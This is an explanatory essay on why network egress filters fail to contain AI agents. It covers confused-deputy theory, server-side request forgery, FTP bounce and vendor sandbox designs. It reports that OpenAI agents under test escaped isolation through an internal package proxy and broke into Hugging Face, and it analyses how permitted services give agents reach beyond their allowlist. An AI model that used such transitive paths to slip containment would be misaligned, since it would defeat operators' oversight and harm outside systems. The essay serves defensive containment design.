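# Why network-level containment of AI agents fails when targets can be induced to act

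## What does an egress filter do for an AI agent?

Network-level containment limits what an AI agent can do by limiting which other computers it can contact. Its main tool is the egress filter, which allows or blocks outgoing connections from a computer or network. Companies put egress filters on office networks and servers long before AI agents existed, and developers now put them around agents that write code, browse the web or test software for security flaws. The filter limits which systems the agent can contact, but not what those systems then do at the agent's request. This gap mattered in practice in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI, which had no direct internet connection, reached the public internet through an internal server they had permission to use.

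### Agents and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out some of that text as actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The request covers only agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, which are the agents for which containment matters.

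An agent that can type commands can run nearly any program, so operators usually run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits access to outside systems and data. The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that its testing software stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in as the model requests them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar design for its own platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes every call to the model, and the sandbox holds no key that would let code inside it do the same.

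AISI describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. An operator can be strict on one and lax on another. For example, a container (an isolated group of programs that shares its host's operating system) may keep an agent away from the host's files but still let it send requests anywhere on the internet.

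Operators often run the network control on separate equipment, or at least in software outside the agent's machine, because whoever controls a machine can switch off the protections that run on it. This problem is old and not specific to AI. NIST's 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* notes in a footnote that an intruder with administrator rights can disable a firewall installed on an individual computer. Agents often have such rights inside their sandboxes because they need them to install software. On one of Hawk's sandbox types, METR therefore enforces the network rules from outside the virtual machine, so that code inside cannot loosen them. Anthropic similarly routes the network traffic of Claude Code, its coding agent, through a program outside the sandbox.

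Network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation warns that an agent under an attacker's influence could send out secret files if it had unrestricted network access, and could tamper with the system to gain network access if it had unrestricted file access.

### Where a filter can decide

Most filters for agents use an allowlist, so they block every destination that is not on the list. NIST already recommended this approach for ordinary firewalls, advising organisations to block all inbound and outbound traffic that their policy does not expressly permit. Not all software does this by default. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, a group of containers can open any outbound connection until an administrator applies a rule to it. In Hawk, a sandbox can by default reach only the other containers in its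 own test and the service that looks up host names.

To apply a list, a filter needs something to compare with it, and there are roughly three choices.

The simplest egress filters check network addresses. Data crosses a network in packets, each marked with its source and destination addresses, its protocol and usually a port number, which indicates the kind of service at the other end. A packet filter compares these markings with its rules and ignores the contents. The rules in Kubernetes' *Network Policies* work at this level. They are quick and fairly robust, but an address gives little information about what a service does, and one address may serve many unrelated websites. As of version 1.36, the Kubernetes rules also cannot log the connections they block or accept, so an operator who wants a record has to add another tool.

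A filter can instead go by host name, such as example.com, which suits the people who write allowlists because they think in names. According to *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*, AWS's firewall takes the name from the opening message of an encrypted connection or from a header in an unencrypted web request. The difficulty is that the client's own software writes both. By default the firewall does not check that the name belongs to the address at the other end, but AWS now offers an option that does, by requiring that the address came from a lookup of that name.

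Filtering by host name is also coarse. Claude Code's built-in filter allows or blocks connections based on the requested host name, without decrypting the traffic, and Anthropic cautions that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for data to leave. Millions of people keep files on github.com, and a filter that checks only the name cannot distinguish a download of a public library from an upload to a stranger's account.

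The most thorough option is a proxy that decides on each request. The client connects to the proxy, and the proxy opens a second connection to the destination, so the two sides never connect directly and the proxy can read what the client asked for. If configured to do so, it can also decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again. NIST lists the drawbacks: reading everything takes time, each kind of traffic needs its own handling, and the generic handlers that vendors supply for unfamiliar protocols tend to let traffic tunnel straight through.

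An egress filter can limit what an agent sends to the hosts it is allowed to reach. For hosts on a strict allowlist, Hawk's proxy normally accepts only web request types meant for reading, with at most one byte of attached data. On GitHub and two similar sites, an agent can copy a code repository but cannot push changes to it. METR acknowledges that information can still leave in the web address or headers, and that the rule does not control "what a host does on a GET", the ordinary request to read a page.

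Better inspection can help with the other limits, by catching a false host name or a suspicious upload, but not with the last one, because it cannot control what the recipient does after the request arrives.

### The connection the filter does not check

Suppose an egress filter lets an agent's machine, A, contact a server, B, and nothing else. The agent requests a file that B does not have, so B opens its own connection to a third machine, C, fetches the file and passes it back. The filter on A allows the connection from A to B because that connection is on its list. The connection from B to C starts at B and carries B's address, so it falls under the rules for B, if there are any.

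All three types of ordinary egress filter behave this way. In Kubernetes, the rules apply to connections with a selected container at one or both ends and, according to the documentation, "are not relevant to other connections". NIST noted a related gap in 2009, which is that traffic between two machines inside the same network may never pass through the network's firewall.

Nothing improper has happened in the example. Fetching things for others is what many servers are for. A system that acts for a caller while using access of its own is a deputy, and the term carries no blame. Two further terms cover the cases where something does go wrong:

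- A **confused deputy** is a deputy that a caller has induced to use its own access for a purpose that the caller had no right to pursue.
- **Server-side request forgery** (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a caller make a server send requests to destinations that the caller should not reach through it.

An operator can also put a filter on B, but B generally needs wider access than A to be useful, so B's filter has to be looser than A's.

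### Why agents keep some network access

Cutting off the agent's network access would avoid the problem, and operators sometimes do this. METR has a setting that removes all network access from a container, and suggests it for containers that hold reference solutions or hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts in the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, run with full internet access, and the agent then runs with access off by default. This works when someone can predict what the job will need and install it beforehand.

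Often nobody can predict every host an agent will need. Programmers assemble software from packages, ready-made components downloaded from public registries, and an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another one. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot cloud agent shows how many hosts even a restricted setting can allow. Copilot's firewall is on by default, and so is a recommended allowlist that covers operating-system repositories, container registries, the package registries of a dozen programming languages, certificate authorities and the hosts that supply web browsers for automated testing.

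A package proxy is an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies for machines without internet access. With a proxy, the agent's allowlist needs only one entry, and the operator can watch and control downloads in one place. The proxy is also a deputy, because it fetches packages from the internet on the agent's behalf.

AISI notes in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* that many of its evaluations require outside services it does not control. An agent may have to read documentation, work with code repositories, use third-party tools, or encounter hostile web content so that testers can observe how it responds.

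An agent running a security test needs a target that responds to it. For these tests, METR requires a sandbox that blocks everything by default, with exceptions for whatever the engagement explicitly covers. Here, "in-scope system" means any system the agent has permission to contact, whether as a tool, a supporting service or the target of a security test. The allowlist doesn't distinguish between these roles, since each entry records only a destination. But a target is an unusual entry, because the agent's assignment is to make it do something its owner did not intend.

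### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

Until July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested its models in an environment that combined most of these elements. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described this environment in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Each run got its own isolated container. The aim was to give the agent a usable computer, with a command line, Python, a browser and the means to install packages, while controlling the network boundary separately from the container. Some tasks were meant to run without internet or tools, and others got limited browsing or package installation.

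The containers were not supposed to contact public registries for packages. They used internal mirrors instead, including a copy of JFrog's package server, Artifactory, that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI says it did this to reduce direct contact with the outside and make operation more reliable. When a task needed web content, staff could add a service called WebCache, which let the agent reach internet material under centrally enforced controls.

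OpenAI was concerned about fairly conventional risks: uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into which model had done what on the network. It restricted network access further for its cybersecurity tests. In its first public statement on the incident, dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through the internal proxy.

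This was a reasonable design. The boundary was outside the container, and in the cybersecurity tests the agents were given access to a single supporting service instead of the long list of public hosts that Copilot's agent can reach by default. The design included most of what the vendors' documentation recommends. Its weakness, which every package proxy shares, was that the proxy could open connections that the agents could not. OpenAI concluded after the incident that withholding direct internet access is insufficient when agents can reach and exploit shared services that offer "transitive paths" outside.

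### What the filter achieves

A working egress filter still stops direct connections to unlisted destinations, and much harm requires such a connection. Anthropic is thinking especially of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If the attacker's server is not on the list, an agent that follows those instructions cannot send files directly to it or download a malicious script from it.

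In practice, an egress filter may not cover everything an agent runs. GitHub's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools. Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers shell commands and the programs they start, but leaves the agent's other tools to a separate permission system. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past its firewall and that customers should not treat it as a comprehensive solution.

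Filters also prevent accidents, which may be most of their everyday value. In 2025 AISI said its main current concern was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, although it was already testing whether agents could escape their sandboxes. An agent that follows an outdated instruction to the wrong server gets an error message instead of causing harm. Hawk's standard sandboxes cannot reach METR's core cloud network or the machines of other test runs, regardless of an individual task's network settings.

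An egress filter can also produce a record of where an agent tried to connect. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change, with the address and the command responsible. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones. Codex logs the filter's decisions to allow or deny, and OpenAI's security team can read them alongside the user's original request and the results of the agent's commands. Such logs can show that an agent contacted the package proxy, but investigators need the proxy's own records to see which hosts it contacted next.

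## Why does limiting an agent's contacts not limit its effects?

Computer scientists described this gap long before AI agents existed. They were writing about programs and files on shared machines, but their argument applies to networks with little change if we replace programs with servers and the right to open a file with a permitted connection.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells it as a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which language features people used, so the compiler kept statistics in a file of its own. To let it update that file, staff gave the compiler permission to write to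 any file in its home directory.

Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file and never opened it. The customer gave the compiler the file's name, and the compiler used its own access to write to it. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had access, which it did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its caller and its licence, and no way to specify which it meant to use for which file.

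Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong when staff added the licence for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, staff would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The same thing can happen on a network. If an administrator gives a server a new outgoing connection, all of its callers may be able to cause more effects than before, even though their own allowlists stay the same.

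Hardy found a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to its home directory, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want the output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for every new one. Tymshare eventually let programs choose which of their two authorities to use for each request. This would have stopped the customer, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things programs needed access to. Hardy's last written version of the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

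*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems and AI agents, reduces the story to four conditions:

1. The user does not hold some privilege.
2. The deputy does hold it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, the deputy exercises the privilege.

This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes deputies that work as intended. A package proxy meets all four conditions whenever it does its job of fetching a package from the internet for an agent with no internet access. The compiler's case differs because nobody intended customers to be able to overwrite the billing file. In *Permity*, a mailing-list thread that David Nicol started in August 2026, the computer scientist Mark Miller describes the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant has more authority than intended. A record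 of connections may not be enough to tell a working deputy from a confused one, because the machines may take the same steps whether or not anyone intended the result.

### Permission and authority

"Permission" and "authority" overlap in ordinary use, but computer scientists who work on access control distinguish them. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), define a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority is the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

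In their example, Alice may read a password file and send Bob messages, but Bob may not read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the file, he has the authority to read it, although he still lacks the permission. His authority depends partly on Alice's permissions to read the file and message him, and partly on her behaviour, since she could have declined to send anything.

Alan Karp, another contributor to the *Permity* thread, gives a more familiar case. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a website's home page. But when a visitor asks for the page, the server reads the file and sends the contents, so every visitor has the authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

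Karp adds that a caller's authority changes when the service changes its behaviour, even if the caller's permissions stay the same. This is a problem for anyone who approves an allowlist once and then relies on it. If the owner of a listed service adds a feature that fetches outside files for callers, the agent can cause fetches that it could not cause before, even though the list is unchanged and the filter still enforces it correctly.

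Miller and Shapiro define a base system as the part that sets the rules of permissible action, as distinct from the programs that run under those rules. The base system "manipulates only permissions", and authority results from those permissions together with what the programs do. By this definition, an egress filter is part of the base system. It can add or remove an agent's permission to open a connection, but it can set the agent's authority only through permissions.

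They also point out that the much older principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, is ambiguous. It could mean least permission or least authority, and they call the difference enormous. An agent with two entries on its allowlist may have about as little permission as it can work with and still have a great deal of authority.

### De jure and de facto transfer

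Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). A formal model called Take-Grant could already determine exactly when a user could obtain the right to read a file. Bishop and Snyder objected that this was incomplete, because a user who cannot obtain the right may still obtain the file's information.

They therefore separated two kinds of acquisition. In a de jure acquisition, the user uses a direct right to get the information. In a de facto acquisition, the user gets it without necessarily having such a right, usually with help from others. Suppose Baker and Charlie each have private files and share a mailbox file that both can read and write. Baker asks Charlie to copy a private file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy once Charlie has made it. A third user, Abel, who can obtain the right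 to read the mailbox can also read the copy, even if Charlie believed that only Baker would see it.

Bishop and Snyder drew such systems as graphs. Each point is an active subject, such as a user, or a passive object, such as a file, and each arrow is a right to read, write, or transfer rights. They proved that, if nobody's rights change, information can pass from one point to another if and only if the recipient can read the source directly or a chain of pulls and pushes connects them. In a pull, the party nearer the recipient reads from the farther one, and in a push, the farther party writes to the nearer one. The party that pulls or pushes must be active, so two passive objects in a row block the chain. Checking for a chain takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so even a large network is quick to check once someone has drawn it accurately.

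Their main results concern reading, but they also show that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives the conditions under which a user can send information to a distant point. Both directions matter for containment, since an agent that can get data to a distant machine may be able to influence what that machine does.

### Two kinds of bound

It is usually impossible to predict everything a set of programs will do, so analysts look for an upper bound, a set of effects that the programs' real authority cannot exceed. As Miller and Shapiro explain for permissions, such a bound can reliably rule out an effect or leave it possible, but it can never confirm that the programs can cause it.

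The simplest bound, which Miller and Shapiro call an arrangement-only bound, uses only the connections. Anything that a chain of permitted interactions leads to counts as a "maybe", whatever the programs along the chain are supposed to do. If the analyst also knows how some of the programs behave, some of the "maybes" become "noes", giving a tighter, partially behavioural bound.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) precisely defines permission and authority in a small model programming language. It distinguishes topological bounds, which concern connections, from behavioural bounds, which concern conduct. It also distinguishes current bounds from eventual ones, which matters because connections change. A network map drawn today gives a current bound, which may be out of date once an administrator opens a new route or a program gains new access.

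### A worked example

Suppose an agent's allowlist contains only a package proxy and a practice target for a security test. The proxy can reach three package registries and the open internet, which counts here as a single node (a point in the graph). The target can reach a log server, which can reach a database.

The agent's permitted contacts are the two systems on its list. For the worst-case bound, start with those two and keep adding whatever the systems already counted can reach. The first step gives the proxy and the target. The second adds the three registries, the internet and the log server, which brings the total to seven. The third adds the database, and then there is nothing left to add:

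2 + 5 + 1 = 8

An operator can reduce this number without changing the agent's allowlist, by limiting what the listed systems can reach. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and assumes that the registries have no onward connections.

| Arrangement | Nodes in the worst-case bound | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Proxy, target, three registries, internet, log server, database | 8 |
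| Proxy limited to its three registries | Proxy, target, three registries, log server, database | 7 |
| Target cut off from the log server | Proxy, target, three registries | 5 |
| Static package store in place of the proxy | Package store, target | 2 |

The agent has two permitted contacts in every row, but the bound falls from eight to two. Someone who reviewed only the agent's filter would see no difference between the first row and the third.

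The totals measure reach, not danger. Limiting the proxy removes only one node, but that node stands for the whole internet, so this is probably the most valuable change in the table. The second row also assumes that no registry will fetch files from elsewhere on request. If one would, the row would have to include everything that registry could reach.

Cutting the target off from the log server puts both the log server and the database out of the agent's reach, because the agent's only route to the database runs through the log server. But the operator has to cut the connection in both directions. On some networks, the log server opens a connection to each machine to collect its records, so a map of which machines can contact which shows no arrow from the target to the log server. Data from the target still arrives there, and an agent that controls the target can influence that data. Bishop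 and Snyder's rules cover this case because they apply whether the receiver pulls the data or the sender pushes it.

The total in the bottom row is two because a static store is close to what Bishop and Snyder call an object. It holds files that someone put there in advance, and it does not open connections for a caller. But a passive file can still carry information from a user who writes to it to another who reads it, as in their mailbox example. The total therefore also assumes that the agent can read from the store but cannot change what other machines will later read.

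### Why the worst case overstates

The figure of eight assumes that the proxy, the target and the log server will do anything their connections allow, for any caller. Well-behaved services are much more restrictive, so the agent may be able to affect fewer than eight systems. A proxy that works as intended fetches packages and refuses other requests. A log server may add the entries it receives to a database and do nothing else for the machines that send them. In that case the agent could at most add log entries, a small effect compared with reading or deleting the database.

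Bishop and Snyder's conditions assume perfect cooperation from everyone along the chain, and they concede that this may be prudent but "perhaps it is not very realistic". One remedy they suggest is to count how many parties would have to cooperate, since many collaborators are harder to enlist than a few. In the original network, the agent needs only the proxy's cooperation to reach the internet, but it needs both the target's and the log server's to reach the database. This count is a rough guide at best, because a bug in one deputy may be easier to exploit than another deputy's normal service, and two machines that run the same software may share the same flaw.

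Miller and Shapiro's stronger complaint is that a bound based only on connections treats every program as hostile, and so ignores the limits imposed by programs built to restrict access. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a resource called Carol, but also wants to be able to withdraw his access later. She gives Bob a small forwarding program that passes his messages to Carol until she switches it off. An analysis based only on connections must allow for the forwarder giving Bob direct access to Carol, even though Alice built it to prevent that.

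Analyzing permissions alone leads to the opposite error. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. In this example, Bob would not appear on the list for Carol, because his only permission is for the forwarder. The list would mislead the officer because Alice followed good practice and limited Bob's access. A search for machines with direct internet access would likewise miss an agent behind a package proxy.

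Engineers have tried to use restrictive programs without tracing every chain. *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (2017) defines authority non-transitively, so a module that holds a restricted wrapper around a powerful resource does not automatically count as holding the resource itself. This makes a design easier to reason about, but that reasoning holds only if the wrapper actually enforces the restriction.

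How much an operator should assume about a program's behaviour depends on the program. Miller and Shapiro recommend an arrangement-only analysis for potential adversaries, and allow more optimistic assumptions for programs the analyst has some confidence in understanding. Their forwarder is only a few lines long, so a programmer can read it and check what it does. A commercial package server is far larger. Its owner may have good reason to trust it in ordinary use but be unable to rule out a flaw that would let a caller make it do something else.

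It is harder to justify assuming that the practice target will behave as designed, because the agent's task is to make it misbehave. A limit on the agent's effects that depends on this assumption would fail if the agent succeeded. The operator should therefore assume the worst case and count everything the target can reach as something the agent could affect.

### The premise behind a filter

An egress filter confines an agent's effects to the systems on its list only if those systems do not pass its requests on. A safety argument based on such a filter usually leaves this premise unstated. Its one stated premise is that the agent can contact only the listed systems, which is not enough to show that it cannot affect anything else.

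An operator can test the filter by trying to connect to unlisted destinations and checking that each attempt fails. This shows only that the agent can't contact those destinations directly, not whether the machines on the list can be induced to contact them on its behalf. Those machines may belong to another team or company, and they may have been running for years with connections that nobody has written down.

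The hidden premise is false for a package proxy, which is designed to fetch files on demand. The operator knows and accepts this, so the argument needs a narrower premise, for example that the proxy will fetch only packages and only from certain registries. This is more plausible, but it is a claim about how a particular piece of software will respond to every request the agent might send. For a practice target, as discussed above, the operator should make no such assumption.

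To support the hidden premise, one can show either that the permitted systems have no connections to other systems, as in the last row of the table, or that they will refuse improper requests they could carry out. The first is usually easier to show, because nobody has to anticipate what the agent will ask for.

Miller and Shapiro make a related distinction in discussing Butler Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to stop a service from leaking its customer's data. Their solution works for a program that the customer starts in an environment the customer created, because the customer can then see that the program has no other connections. They do not propose to confine a service that is already running elsewhere, because the customer cannot tell what else it has access to. An agent in a new container resembles the newly started program, but the proxy and other shared services it contacts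 are usually already running elsewhere.

### Do capability systems remove the problem?

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which his article's subtitle suggests might have been invented to deal with the confused deputy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. In a capability version of Tymshare's system, the compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and each customer would pass in a capability for the file that should receive debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct debugging output to it, because the compiler would not accept a file name instead.

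Miller and Shapiro illustrate the same idea with two Unix commands that copy a file. With "cp", the user gives the program two file names. The program opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With "cat" and redirection, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program. The program could work with access to those two files alone, although on ordinary Unix it still runs with all the user's access.

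Miller, Yee and Shapiro make the strongest version of the claim in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They attribute the problem to ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. When a program asks Unix to open a file, it presents no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program is running under. In the common kind of confused deputy attack, a malicious caller names a resource that it has no right to use. They argue that this "simply cannot occur" if a resource can be named only by a capability for it.

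Access based on network location works like ambient authority. A package proxy's connections are filtered under the proxy's own rules, and the proxy does not have to indicate whether it is making them for itself or for a caller. The agent typically gives the proxy a name, and the proxy supplies the access, as the compiler did at Tymshare. A capability design would therefore address a real weakness.

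Miller and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies, not that it guarantees this, because a deputy must still keep track of which capability is for which purpose. They compare a careless deputy to someone who arrives at a locked door and tries every key on the ring. *Confused deputy*, a post from the same research community, adds that their argument applies only to deputies that use capabilities for every reference to a resource. Many normal deputies do not meet this condition even in a capability system, although according to the post most of them are not vulnerable anyway.

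In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave the first formal definition, for a programming language, of freedom from confused-deputy attacks, and showed that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. According to *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), capabilities stop a caller from supplying a reference to something it has no right to use, but not from influencing how the deputy uses its own capabilities. For example, the caller might control a value that the deputy writes to a sensitive location, or a condition that determines which of several sensitive writes the deputy performs.

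Even after Hardy's repair, a customer could still influence the compiler's statistics file without holding a capability for it. The statistics depend on the programs that customers submit, so a customer could distort them by compiling the same odd program a thousand times. Tymshare might reasonably have ignored that, but the same kind of influence would matter more if the deputy held a capability for the open internet and let its callers choose what to fetch.

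Rajani and colleagues also studied provenance tracking, a defence in which the system records everyone who has influenced each value. A version that tracks only direct influence misses cases where a caller affects which action the deputy takes. Full tracking covers these cases, and in their formal model it prevents confused-deputy attacks without the extra restrictions that the weaker methods need. The proof allows for endorsement, in which a program deliberately accepts outside input as trustworthy. Useful deputies probably cannot avoid endorsement, because a package proxy, for example, has to let its callers choose which package to fetch.

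According to *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), capabilities deal with the classic case of a single call, but in a chain of services one program may hold access from several unrelated sources at once. Under an earlier result that the paper preserves, each request carries a set of privileges assigned at its origin, and later steps may use only those privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a package proxy from using its own internet access for an agent whose request did not include that access. The operator would have to grant it to the agent explicitly, perhaps in a limited form. The agent could still cause the fetch, but its authority to do so would appear in its own list of privileges.

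All of these methods also depend on the deputy's software following the rules. Miller and Shapiro say that their paper examines models rather than implementations, and that it leaves out covert channels, which carry information by means the system's designers did not intend for communication. In a security test, the agent may take over the target completely. It can then use every capability the target holds, for any purpose, and careful labelling inside the target's original software no longer helps. Capabilities would still limit the damage if the target held only a few of them, for the same reason that the bound in the worked example fell when the target lost its connection to the log server.

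## How can a permitted system act on a caller's behalf?

A system on an agent's allowlist can cause effects elsewhere in at least four ways. It can fetch something the caller names, redirect a client to another address, call another service as part of its work, or store material that another system reads later. All four are common on the internet and caused security problems long before AI agents existed. The table assumes a filter that checks only the agent's own connections.

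| Behaviour | Who opens the second connection | Whose access it uses | What the agent's filter records | Class of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | The permitted server | The server's | A connection to the server | Limit what the server will fetch and where it can connect |
| Redirecting | The client that follows the redirect | That client's | Both connections if the agent's machine is the client, otherwise only the agent's connection to the deputy | Check every new address, or refuse to follow redirects |
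| Calling another service | The permitted service | Usually the service's own account | A connection to the first service | Pass on the original caller's identity and check it |
| Storing | Usually the system that later reads the material | The reader's | An upload, perhaps days earlier | Restrict who can write, and treat stored material as untrusted |

### Fetching and redirecting

When a chat program shows a preview of a linked page, the chat company's server downloads the page first. That server may be able to reach internal machines that outsiders cannot. *Server Side Request Forgery*, an entry in a 2023 list of risks by the security non-profit OWASP, explains that an attacker may be able to exploit such a feature even when a firewall protects the destination. The entry lists link previews and file imports among the features that have made the problem more common, and warns that developers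 cannot always eliminate the risk.

Adobe's *Server-side request forgery (SSRF)*, a guide for developers, ranks defences by effectiveness. The best is to let no users, or only the most trusted ones, supply addresses. The next best is to accept only part of an address, so that the application chooses the host and the user chooses only the page. An operator can also filter the server's outgoing connections, which helps if the application's checks fail.

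Redirects are even more common. When a page has moved, the old site replies with the new address, and most clients go there automatically. If the client is the agent's own machine, an egress filter works well because it checks the new address like any other. A redirect becomes a problem when a deputy follows it. A fetching service might approve the address a caller supplies, then follow a redirect to an address it would have refused. To prevent this, the service has to check every new address or stop following redirects.

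### Calling and storing

When a customer places an order with an online shop, the shop's server may contact a stock database, a payment company and a mail service. The customer contacts only the shop. The database accepts the request because it comes from the shop's account, and may have no information about which customer prompted it.

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the confused deputy by this loss of information. Its entry, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, describes a product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, and so appears to be the source itself. GCVE's copy of the entry, under the same title, lists strong mutual authentication as one remedy, in which each party proves its identity to the other. This keeps strangers out, but it does not help much if the database correctly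 identifies the shop and still cannot tell on whose behalf the shop is asking. The shop also has to pass on the customer's identity, and the database has to use it when deciding what to allow.

Stored material is the hardest of the four to trace. Suppose an agent may write to a shared folder, and a program on another machine loads the folder's contents into a database every night. If the agent writes to the folder in the afternoon, its filter records the write, but the database changes hours later, through a connection the agent did not open and possibly after the agent has stopped running. The folder works like Bishop and Snyder's shared mailbox, except that its reader is a program that acts on what it reads. The operator can restrict who may write to the folder. The owner of the nightly program can make it check what it loads, or give it an account that can add records but not delete them.

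### Flaws and features

Any of these behaviours is a flaw if the service was never meant to do it for that caller, and a feature if the service worked as designed.

In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed an SSRF flaw in Exchange, its mail server software, that let outsiders send requests under the server's identity. Intruders used this and related flaws to break into an estimated 30,000 US organisations. Microsoft could patch the flaw without removing anything customers wanted.

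A patch of this kind makes a program do what its makers intended, so it has nothing to fix if the program already does. Link previews have to fetch pages, and a package proxy such as OpenAI's has to fetch packages. Even if the owner installs every update the day it comes out, the server can still open connections for its callers. To change that, someone has to decide to limit what the feature does or what the server can access while running it. Either decision may inconvenience legitimate users, which is probably why such decisions often come late.

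Patching also removes only the flaws that somebody has found and reported. An operator who relies on it assumes that nobody, including the agent, will find the next flaw before the vendor does.

Whether a behavior is a flaw or a feature also depends on the caller, since the same fetch can be harmless when an employee requests it and a breach when a stranger does.

### FTP bounce

The clearest early example of a dangerous feature is in the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), long a standard way to move files between computers. An FTP client opens one connection to the server to send commands. To deliver a file, the server opens a second connection to an address the client supplies. This is normally the client's own address, but the 1985 standard let the client name any machine.

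*FTP Security Considerations* (Allman and Ostermann, 1999) explains that FTP allowed this so that a client could tell one server to send a file directly to another. Someone with a slow modem could then move a large file between two distant machines without downloading it and uploading it again.

It also let callers make a server connect to machines they could not reach themselves. People had been discussing this problem, called FTP bounce, for several years when CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes security warnings, issued an advisory in December 1997. CERT/CC described the behaviour as "RFC compliant", meaning that it followed the published internet standard, and for that reason found "no clear-cut solution".

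A longer note by CERT/CC (1998) explains why firewalls failed to stop it. Suppose a company kept a public FTP server behind its firewall, on the same network as a private web server. The firewall blocked outside connections to the web server but allowed them to the FTP server, which was meant for public use. An outsider could therefore contact the FTP server and have it connect to the web server from inside the firewall. The web server's logs would then show the FTP server, not the outsider, as the source of the connection.

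The same trick defeated access rules based on network addresses. Some services then accepted any connection from a trusted machine and required no other proof, so anyone who could direct a trusted FTP server's connections could use those services. Some attacks also relied on files that the caller had placed on the server beforehand, an early example of stored material causing harm later. Allman and Ostermann mention forged email as one possible result.

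CERT/CC considered it best for security to prevent the server from connecting to arbitrary machines. A restricted server would send files back only to the client that had asked for them. This broke server-to-server transfer, and CERT/CC warned that some sites might depend on it, although it had received no first-hand reports of such a case. It also noted that the standard required server software to include the feature but did not require operators to leave it on.

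Vendors used that freedom in different ways. Microsoft's server refused a request if the address in it differed from the client's own. From version 2.2.0, the FreeBSD operating system refused third-party connections unless an administrator allowed them. Some other vendors added a setting that let customers choose. Vendors often shipped these changes as patches, even though the old software had followed the standard correctly. They had decided that a useful feature was no longer worth its risk, at least by default.

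Narrower fixes gave only partial protection. Sun changed its FTP server so that it would not connect to the low port numbers reserved for well-known services such as mail. Allman and Ostermann suggest the same restriction but point out that services on higher port numbers would stay exposed. OpenBSD, another free operating system, changed the vulnerable services instead of its FTP server, so that they refused connections from the port FTP servers used for sending files. This protected OpenBSD machines even from unrepaired FTP servers, but it didn't protect other machines that an OpenBSD server might contact.

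For sites that kept the feature, CERT/CC recommended a filter between the FTP server and any internal machine that trusted callers by address. This was still network filtering, but it applied to the server's connections instead of the caller's. Allman and Ostermann add that before sending a restricted file, a server should check the address at the other end of both connections, because a trusted machine may have opened the first while the second leads outside the organisation.

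### The browser as deputy

A deputy need not be a server. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), it is the user's own web browser.

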